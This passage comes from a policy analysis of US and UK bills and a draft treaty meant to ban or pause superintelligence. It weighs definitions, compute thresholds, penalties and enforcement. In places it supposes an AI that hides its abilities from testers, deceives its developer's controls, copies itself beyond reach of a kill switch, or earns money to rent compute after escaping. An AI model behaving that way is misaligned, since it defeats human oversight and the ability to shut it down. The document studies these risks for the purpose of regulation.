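The second test could still cover such a system, since it concerns what a system could do to humanity, regardless of its exam results. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that capacity depends on access as well as intelligence. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and very dangerous with control of a thousand laboratories. The department would have to decide whether to judge the model alone or together with everything its developer has connected to it.

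| System | Exceeds humans in most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Doubtful | Unlikely |
| AGI equal to a typical professional | No, though it would meet the summary's "match or exceed" | Depends on its access and numbers |
| Specialised system that designs pathogens | No | Possibly |
| System A | Only in comparison with average adults | Probably not |
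| System B | Yes | Probably, but hard to prove |

The summary's first test would probably have covered System A too, because professional-level office work spans a broad range of tasks. Its developer would then have faced dissolution for selling a system that does little more than skilled clerical work.

### Proving it before anyone builds it

A ban on developing superintelligence has to work before the system exists, when nobody can test it. The bill's sponsors compare its prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Physicists can calculate whether a bomb design will explode, and inspectors can recognise enriched uranium, but AI developers have no equally reliable way to tell what a training run will produce.

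Developers can predict some aspects of a model's performance. OpenAI accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report. But in the same report, it warned that some abilities remained hard to forecast. System B is even harder to predict because it uses new methods, so results from earlier models may be a poor guide. Even Britain's AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its hardest network test.

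Testers could examine unfinished versions of B during training, although B might hide what it can do. The evidence would be much better after training, but by then the developer would already have done what the law forbids.

Criminal law makes the problem worse. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill's prison terms are for certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. If B's developer had an internal forecast with a 30% chance of superintelligence and went ahead anyway, that forecast would be strong evidence of recklessness. A developer that made no forecast would be harder to convict, so the threat of prison could discourage research that would warn of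 danger.

The bill also penalizes attempts, so prosecutors could in principle bring charges before a system is finished. An attempt charge generally requires proof of intent, which some AI companies make easy by announcing that they are building superintelligence. However, they could stop announcing it and continue the same work.

The approval system shifts much of the burden to the company. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the new department would write rules requiring firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Stan adds that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. An official who doubted a plan could ask for more evidence without having to convince a jury. A company denied approval could go to court. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges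 no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they would ultimately decide what "most domains" means.

Even if the department does its job well, caution would lead it to block some AI systems that would have been legal. If it refused every training run with at least a 5% chance of producing superintelligence, and those runs had a 10% chance on average, nine out of ten refusals would block such a system. Most of these systems would be powerful but ordinary, like System A, so a strictly enforced ban on superintelligence would also limit transformative AI.

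### Warning signs

The bill tries to avoid the problem of proof by using "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Casar highlighted a ban on systems that have them. The characteristics Roll Call lists are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban.

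Testers can look for such abilities in a system far short of superintelligence. But the ability to deceive humans is much too broad a criterion. Today's models can already write a convincing lie on request, so a literal reading would outlaw nearly every chatbot. A workable rule would cover deception aimed at the developer's controls, as the state laws do.

Modifying its own functions could likewise mean anything from saving notes for later use to redesigning the training process. The sponsors seem most worried about the latter. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and the sponsors' release says the bill would halt AI's ability to develop new AI "instead of humans". A rule limited to AI developing new AI would be easier to apply than either definition of superintelligence,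 because an inspector could check whether people or AI had designed a company's latest model.

### How far the pause would reach

The pause depends on compute, so it would bar B's developer from starting to train B even if no one could show that B would be superintelligent. While it lasted, the pause would therefore do more than the ban to prevent superintelligence.

It would also stop many other models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the number grew at a steady rate between those dates, there were roughly 47 to 69 when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and developers would add another 20 to 65 in the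 following year.

A one-year pause would therefore delay roughly 20 to 65 models, hardly any of which would be superintelligent. These figures are worldwide, and an American law could not stop a Chinese company from training in China, so the number of American models would be smaller. The figures also exclude unreleased models, which the pause would cover.

The EU uses the same threshold, but crossing it there leads mainly to testing and paperwork, which burden developers less than a halt would. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would exempt around half of the models, judging by Kumar and Manning's forecasts for both levels. But, as under the state laws, a developer with better methods might then train something like System B without reaching the threshold.

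The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan, so its length is uncertain. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the new department took as long, the pause would last about two and a half years.

Tying the end of the pause to staffing is a mistake. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and senators could do the same by refusing to confirm nominees. A president who wanted faster development could quickly fill the department with people ready to approve everything. Either way, the length of the pause would not depend on whether AI had become safer. Congress could instead list the tests and security standards that must exist before training resumes, and set a date by which it must vote on any extension.

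### The sponsors' case

Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control of the technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. His office cites the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. It also cites the use of AI to create new viruses, which it fears could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people.

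The companies had also promised to stop in some circumstances. Sanders's office quotes Meta as saying that it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology became too advanced to operate safely, and it cites a similar commitment by Anthropic from 2023. It argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these commitments. A company that keeps such a promise alone loses customers to rivals that don't. A law that stops all of them at once removes that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

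Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and that no other industry sets its own level of acceptable risk. He is right that drug and aircraft makers need official approval before they can sell their products. That comparison supports the bill's approval system, but the nuclear comparison fits the ban better, since drug regulators don't forbid companies to work on an entire class of medicine because an early version might be dangerous.

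Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support is notable because the bill would hurt their employers, but a handful of signatories can't show what most of their colleagues think.

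### Objections to the permanent ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, prefers a regulated pause to a ban. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took a similar position on the Sanders–Casar bill, praising its sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

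Nobody knows whether humans will be able to control superintelligence in 2045, and a permanent ban would apply even if researchers had found a reliable way to do it. By then the ban might be preventing the discovery of cures that lesser systems couldn't find. Supporters can reply that no American statute is permanent, because a later Congress can repeal it. They can add that a temporary ban might lapse because of lobbying before anyone had solved the safety problem.

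A ban that lifted only once a developer proved to the regulator that it could control its system would satisfy both sides fairly well. No developer could prove this today, so for now the ban would have the same effect as a permanent one. It would also give companies a reason to pay for research on control. Scholz himself said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is compatible with lifting it one day, and the limit that Altman and Brockman proposed in November could loosen as safety improved.

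### Objections to the pause

The loss of benefits is a bigger problem for the pause than for the ban, because the loss would begin immediately and affect systems that people want now. Suppose System A would raise consumption by 10% a year. A two-year delay would leave people about 17% poorer in each later year than without the delay, for as long as that growth continued. Anyone who died during those two years of an illness that System A could have helped to cure would lose much more.

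Casar responded that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. Much scientific AI uses less compute than the bill's threshold. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Existing chatbots would not automatically disappear either, according to Tom's Guide. But the models most useful for general research are above the threshold, so the pause would still hold back medical research. It would also not cover small protein-design models, which could help someone make a weapon.

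Opponents also argue that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The comparison supports a treaty but not a pause before one, because Reagan kept building American missiles while he negotiated. The bill's pause would start immediately, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

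President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. If the lead were that large, the country could pause briefly without losing it. But a pause of two and a half years would probably end the lead if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

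The competition argument is much weaker against the ban on superintelligence than against the pause. If nobody can control such a system, a country gains nothing by building it first, and might even be worse off, since the system would start out on that country's computers. But a country that paused ordinary frontier AI would give up real advantages in business and cyber defence to rivals that could control what they built. Based on this argument, Congress could reasonably pass the ban without the pause, or replace the pause with approval for each large training run.

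Critics also argue that governments don't need a new department. In early September the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI and favour each sector's existing rules, according to Forkast. This approach suits System A much better than System B, which no sector's regulator would deal with before its release.

### The politics after November

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Opinion on the issue doesn't divide neatly between left and right. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Others on the left suspect that talk of an AI apocalypse is a form of advertising for the industry and would rather focus on the harm AI does to people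 now.

Tom's Guide described the bill as still in committee. It will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They said it should be a top legislative priority if Democrats retook the House and Senate, which they did in November. That improves the chance of hearings and committee votes but does not make enactment likely before 2029.

Trump told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even getting past a Senate filibuster normally takes 60 votes, so the sponsors would need many Republicans as well as nearly every Democrat.

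Democrats don't agree with one another either. Representative Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much more modest aim. On the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that the act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act is more likely to lead to binding rules, and its planned disclosures about recursive self-improvement would address part of Casar's concern.

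The ban may matter more in the next presidential election. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives see it as a priority for potential Democratic candidates, and quotes Sanders saying they have "got to start talking about it now". Some possible candidates had already chosen milder policies. Shortly before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight.

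Trump has made the term "superintelligence" harder to use. He told the UN that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. Courts would still apply whatever definition Congress wrote, but voters could easily misunderstand a proposal to ban superintelligence if their government used that name for ordinary software, such as a program that answers tax questions.

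### Systems A and B under the bill

The bill covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply to System B before anyone built it. This is its greatest advantage over laws that apply only once a system is sold.

| Provision | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at 10^25 operations | Training stops, if it has not already finished | Training cannot start |
| Charter and plan after the pause | Required | Required, but the plan may resemble A's |
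| Approval before public deployment | Possible, if tests go well | Should be impossible |
| Ban on superintelligence | Depends on the human standard | Applies |
| Precursor rules | Could apply if deception has a broad meaning | Apply, especially to designing a successor |

The bill's effect on System A depends heavily on timing. If the bill became law a month before A's training started, the developer would have to wait for the department to open. If A were already on sale, customers could probably keep using it at first, but the developer could not train an improved version. Once the pause ended, A could plausibly be approved if the department compared it with professionals when applying the ban. None of this would help the office workers A displaced. Sanders's main proposal for sharing the gains from AI, the sovereign wealth fund, is in a separate bill.

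Regulating System B would be hardest after the pause. Its developer could submit a plan for a model with the same compute as A and describe B as an improved version of A. To learn how B differed from A, officials would have to ask what was new about the training methods, how earlier versions performed at AI research, and what the company's own staff expected. If officials missed the difference and approved the plan, the company could train B and use it privately. The company might never need final approval, which applies to public deployment.

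The department could still order B disconnected or made inoperative, a power that Tom's Guide describes, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. This would work if B's developer still controlled every copy, but the department could not disconnect or destroy copies that B had already made on computers nobody knew about.

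## The UK bill to ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain on 8 September 2026, fifteen days before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs in Congress. The American bill would pause all training above a compute threshold. The British bill does neither, and mainly restricts precursors to superintelligence: computing power, certain dangerous skills, and AI that does AI research. Whether this would spare useful AI depends on how well the drafters chose and defined the precursors.

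ControlAI wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The May 2026 text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 sections. Two articles by lawyers from September 2026, Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, describe the same ban, approach to precursors and duty to seek an international agreement. The definition of superintelligence they quote differs from the May draft in one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". Individual offences and penalties could still have changed between May and September.

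### Power over the state

The May draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). Unlike the American bill, the draft makes no comparison with human cognitive performance, so a court would not have to decide which humans to use as the standard or in how many domains a system must outperform them. A system that could disable the army's communications would count even if it were worse than humans at other tasks.

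However, the definition doesn't require the system to act by itself. In late November a cyberattack forced some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). A court would probably not consider this serious damage to national security. But if similar tools had shut down air-defence radar, they might have met the definition even if a human hacker had directed every step. An amendment ControlAI proposed to another bill has a better definition. It defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

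Because the bill defines superintelligence by power over the state, whether a system qualifies also depends on how strong the state is. If the intelligence services improved their defences, a system could stop counting as superintelligent without changing. This makes some sense in a security law, but it is awkward for a developer who faces prison and cannot know how well the intelligence services would cope. No one can test the definition directly either, because no government would let a model attack its real army. Most of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from its rules on precursors.

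### Three kinds of precursor

| Precursor | What it covers | Treatment in the May draft | Penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Suppliers keep records and report | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them | Fine set by regulation |
| "Accelerants" | Automated AI research | Prohibited | Up to life in prison |

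The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply or control compute in Britain, starting with the largest. Each would keep a register of its customers, how much compute they received and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also regularly tell the government its total capacity and the share that went to each big customer. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law. The draft doesn't limit how much compute anyone may use.

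A skill counts as a precursor only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where human involvement is nominal or perfunctory. The Home Secretary would issue regulations on how developers must avoid improving the four skills, for example by filtering hacking manuals out of the training data and not rewarding a model for break-ins. Developers would also have to manage other abilities, such as programming, that tend to make a model better at hacking.

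The draft bans work designed to materially improve one of these skills, rather than only restricting it. Such work counts as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Good intentions are no defence, so a security company could be prosecuted for training a model to break into networks, even if it only wanted to find its customers' weaknesses before criminals did. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience strategy depends on defenders having such tools. The ban also binds the government, so the Ministry of Defence might not be allowed to train a model that designs armed drones autonomously.

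The draft prohibits automated AI research when the system doing it has "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory could let an AI propose 50 experiments if a researcher approved them before the AI ran them.

But the researcher could approve all 50 in a minute without reading them. Perfunctory involvement doesn't count under the draft's definitions of the four skills, but the draft has no such wording for research. Adding it would close a large loophole, because a company in a hurry has a strong incentive to make approval a formality.

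The rules on skills and research also take effect only once the Home Secretary specifies them in regulations. The draft requires those regulations but sets no deadline, so a reluctant government could delay both sets of rules indefinitely.

### Intent, recklessness and a presumption of risk

A person would commit the main offence by working on superintelligence intentionally or recklessly. They would be reckless if there was a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or help to do so, and they either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise and resources would have stopped.

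Unlike the American bill, the draft gives developers little reason to avoid forecasting what a training run will produce, because a developer that made no forecast could be convicted for failing to consider the risk. The government would also have to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that developers that had taken prescribed measures would not be afraid to report accidental results.

Courts would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in that system's capacity, however weak the system was to begin with. If retraining raised a start-up's model from solving 2 hacking problems out of 100 to solving 12, an expert could easily call the sixfold increase meaningful. The court would then presume the risk, even if the leading models already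 on sale solved 95.

Prosecutors would still have to show that the start-up had behaved unreasonably. The draft doesn't make clear whether the start-up could rebut the presumption with evidence that its model was harmless. Setting a minimum level of skill below which no presumption applied would deal with this.

A court judging recklessness would consider the developer's precautions, but it would give no credit for those designed to manage superintelligence rather than prevent it. System B's developer could not rely on an isolated data centre, constant monitoring or even a good safety case. This is consistent with a ban, but it means the UK ban, like the American one, would stay in force even if researchers found a way to control such systems.

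Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion plus about £2.7 million a day, far more than the American state laws allow. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved and, in most cases, order their destruction. A laboratory that had investors but no sales would face a fine of at most £18 million, so deterring it would depend on confiscation and prison.

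The bill has some drafting errors. For example, the section that sets the fine for ignoring the skill precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection about the Home Secretary's reviews. This is easy to fix, but it matters because courts interpret criminal statutes strictly.

### Could AI transform the economy without handling money?

The bill's supporters say it would leave useful AI alone. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the campaign is "not about AI in general" and that other AI development would continue under a draft his group has shared with the US Congress. Out-Law reported that Sobel told the Commons AI promised "vast benefits" for science, medicine and prosperity, but that superintelligent AI "would not be a tool".

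The skill of acquiring money is a hard test of this claim. An AI has this skill if it can obtain, control or direct money, credit or business income without meaningful human direction, in amounts large enough to buy services, staff or other resources. The draft sets no minimum sum and doesn't require dishonesty. An AI that ran an online shop on its own, earned £200 and spent £20 of it on web hosting would qualify.

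A rule that covered only fraud, and not honest income, would miss much of the danger. A system that had escaped from its developer would need computers to run on, and it could rent them with money earned from translating documents as easily as with stolen money.

An economy could still change enormously even if AI never had the final say over money. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day, and each takes a clerk 30 minutes. The insurer needs about 714 clerks working seven-hour days. If System A prepares every claim and a clerk spends three minutes checking it before paying, the insurer needs about 71. This saves 90% of the labour without letting System A pay anyone, and removing the human check would save only the remaining 10%. A similar change in most offices would easily count as transformative.

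But the draft regulates what a system can do, regardless of what its customers let it do. If A could settle and pay claims on its own, it would have the skill even if every insurer required a human check. A system that does bookkeeping, sales and purchasing at a professional level could probably run a small business if someone gave it a bank account. Training A for office work would therefore improve a restricted skill, and filtering business knowledge out of its training data would make it worse at office work.

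The Home Secretary could make the regulations mild. They would have to be proportionate, and a published assessment, reviewed at least every six months, would have to explain why they restricted no more than necessary. However, the draft doesn't make compliance with the regulations a defence to a charge of recklessness, so A's developer would depend partly on prosecutors choosing not to charge it.

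It would be better to regulate AI's access to money. The law could make a named person or company responsible for every account an AI uses, require spending limits and oblige cloud companies to verify their customers. The bill's definition of acquiring money includes ordinary business. Its definition of manipulation is more carefully drafted and excludes ordinary advertising, because it covers only persuading people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public.

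### Could it do so without automated AI research?

The ban on automated AI research fits the campaign's claim much better. System A does most office work even though it cannot do AI research unaided. An AI could also discover drugs, plan deliveries or teach children without designing another AI.

The main drawback of this ban would be slower progress. The slowdown would be modest at first, because people still supervise most of this research, according to companies' own figures. It would grow as AI got faster. If an AI could finish an experiment in one hour but a person took a day to approve the next, approval would take up 24 of every 25 hours. The delay would also make the ban useful, since it would give people time to understand each step before the next one.

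The ban is too broad in one respect, because it applies to models of any size. Some software automatically searches for the best design for a small model, such as one that recognises birdsong. A student who let this software choose a design without approving each stage could in theory face the same maximum sentence as someone who used AI to build System B. The law could exempt small models while still covering small experiments intended to improve large ones, since laboratories often test new methods on small models first.

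### Inspections and a "kill switch"

Under the May draft, the Home Secretary could send inspectors into a company and require it to give them access to its AI systems. The inspectors could bar the company from watching their tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. If a model's skills approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could order the company to stop using it for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law. The order would be renewable, and the Home Secretary wouldn't have to prove that the model was superintelligent. None of the American state laws allows a similar order.

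Such an order would work only if the company could carry it out. Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services, would let ministers order data centres to shut down as well. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net".

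The government has rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* overstates the problem when it argues that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. Cutting the power in a British data centre would stop a system that had no copies elsewhere. But it wouldn't stop copies abroad, and it might disconnect a hospital that used the same data centre. A few hours' warning would help the hospital switch to a backup, but it would also give an uncontrolled system time to copy itself.

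### The debate in the Lords

Peers had already debated a ban on 29 January 2026, when Labour's Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He used the Warnock committee as his model (Hansard, 2026). The committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Hunt argued that settling the moral question early had helped British embryology, and that AI could benefit in the same way.

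The comparison with Warnock's 14-day rule supports acting early, but it is much easier to check whether an embryo has passed 14 days than whether a system meets a definition of superintelligence. The ban on automated AI research is closer to Warnock's rule, since an inspector could look up who approved an experiment and when.

Clement-Jones attacked the government's policy of regulating AI where people use it, through existing sector regulators. He said this could not work for a system more intelligent than the regulator. His objection applies to System B but not to System A.

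Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted a consultation on regulating AGI, which he considered much closer than superintelligence, and on whether to force companies to let AISI test their models. Lord Patel also doubted that moratoriums would work, and warned against delaying medical research, such as work on how the body's proteins cause disease.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided moratorium would leave superintelligence to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Nuclear weapons had spread even though enriching uranium takes large, visible plants, and he expected superintelligence to be easier to build and hide. This seems doubtful for now. If each chip did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, training System B would take 100,000 chips about 87 days, which is far beyond al-Qaeda's means. But better methods could reduce the computing needed,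 and thieves could copy a finished model instead of training one. Markham's argument also depends on whoever builds superintelligence first being able to control it.

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, defended regulation by sector and said that AISI had tested more than 30 models with the companies' cooperation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI. Three days earlier, a reply apparently from a minister had called superintelligence a subject of debate and said separately that "advanced transformative AI" brought both opportunities and risks (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). The government was therefore already distinguishing the two in Parliament, though not in law.

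### Why the government won't support the bill

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the government said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By October, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far any rules should go (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

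Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for Friday 13 November. MPs usually consider such bills on Fridays, and if time runs out before they reach one, a single objection can stop it from going forward that day.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which AISI said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He proposed four international guardrails, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the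 sand* gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

The government therefore accepts much of Sobel's reasoning but not his ban. It could reasonably object to the bill's uncertain definition of superintelligence and its broad rules on skills. Those objections don't apply to a separate law requiring a person to approve each stage of advanced AI research, which wouldn't have to define superintelligence. It would directly address the danger Burnham described. It would also put British laboratories at some disadvantage until other countries followed, which may be why Burnham wants an international agreement first.

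### Systems A and B under the May draft

| Provision | System A | System B before release |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Probably doesn't cover A | Probably covers B, but hard to prove |
| Compute returns | Show a large customer | Show the same large customer |
| Precautions on skills | Apply, mainly because A can handle money | Apply to all four skills |
| Ban on automated AI research | Doesn't affect office work | Applies if B designs its successor without human approval |
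| Emergency direction | Possible if A became dangerous, for instance at hacking | Possible once officials know about B |

The compute returns would reveal little about the difference between System A and System B. Suppose a supplier has 200,000 chips in Britain and rents half of them to the developer for three months to train System A. The supplier would report one customer with 50% of its capacity, and its register might give the purpose as "model training". The entries for System B would be identical, because B uses the same amount of compute and the supplier knows nothing about the new methods.

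A difference might appear after training. The developer would need more chips for A as sales grew, while with B it would keep using many chips without a new product to explain them. That should make officials curious, but a company training another ordinary model would show the same chip use. The returns could help the Home Office decide where to send inspectors, who would have to test the system themselves.

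If the developer owned its chips, officials might learn even less. A company that controls compute counts as a supplier, so it might have to report its total capacity. But the draft requires a breakdown only of compute "made available" to recipients, and it isn't clear that a company can be its own recipient. The Home Secretary should require companies to report their own use too.

The draft could still stop B earlier than most of the American proposals. The developer would commit an offence before B existed if it used System A's successors to design B without human approval. If people designed B themselves, prosecutors could rely on any evidence that they intended to build superintelligence, or on improvements in hacking and the other skills during training.

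However, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence. If researchers in London designed B and trained it in an American data centre, the law would apply, because a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. The law would not apply if they moved to California before starting, even though B could attack British computers from there.

For that situation, the draft requires the government to prepare plans within six months for a superintelligence developed in Britain or abroad, and to rehearse them at least twice a year. The plans would cover how the armed forces, police and intelligence services would respond and how essential services would keep running. They might help Britain withstand an attack by a system like B for a while, but Britain could not use them to switch it off in California.

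## Treaties that would limit training to prevent superintelligence

A treaty could stop developers from escaping a national ban by moving to another country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Miotti (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, and OpenAI's founders suggested an international inspectorate the same year.

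Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. Each would have a veto on an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues think a halt must be global to last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if only those two countries stopped.

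### The training ceilings

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited, with a few exceptions |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited, with a few exceptions |

A developer in the monitored band would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could authorise larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

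People could keep using models that already exist, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, much like one of the tests in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the definition matters little, because the draft presumes that any developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody has to predict what the finished model could do, which is the hardest thing to prove under the Sanders–Casar bill.

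### How much margin is enough

A ceiling of 10^24 is very low. GPT-4 probably took more than ten times that much compute in 2023, and System A would take 300 times that much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It is also unknown how much compute superintelligence needs. In announcing the draft, MIRI said that the agreement halts all work that advances general AI because we don't know when we might pass a point of no return.

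This uncertainty lowers the safe ceiling on training compute, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose researchers' best estimate is that training a superintelligence takes 10^28 operations, and governments will accept a 1% chance that the true figure is below the ceiling. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, the ceiling must be 3.5 powers of ten below the estimate, at about 3×10^24. System A would use 100 times that much compute and be illegal, even though superintelligence would need 33 times as much as A by the best estimate. If researchers could reduce the standard deviation to half a power of ten, the ceiling could rise to about 7×10^26, and A would be legal.

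The treaty would therefore forbid transformative AI largely because of ignorance, and better forecasting could make it less restrictive. But a compute ceiling of 7×10^26 FLOP would also permit System B, which uses the same amount of compute.

A fixed ceiling on training compute would allow more capable models over time, because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a study which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations in 2029 could be as capable as one that took 27 times as many (2.7×10^25) in 2026. After a little over five years, a developer could legally train the equivalent of System A.

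The coalition could lower the ceiling every year to compensate, but it would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft allows groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. After a 27-fold improvement, less than one H100 could do the work of 16. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong and might not be possible.

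*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a more permissive treaty, which would restrict development only when models came too close to being able to pose global threats. This would probably allow System A. But such a treaty depends on noticing the danger in time, and abilities can appear suddenly, as they did in AISI's hardest network test. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

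### Limits on research

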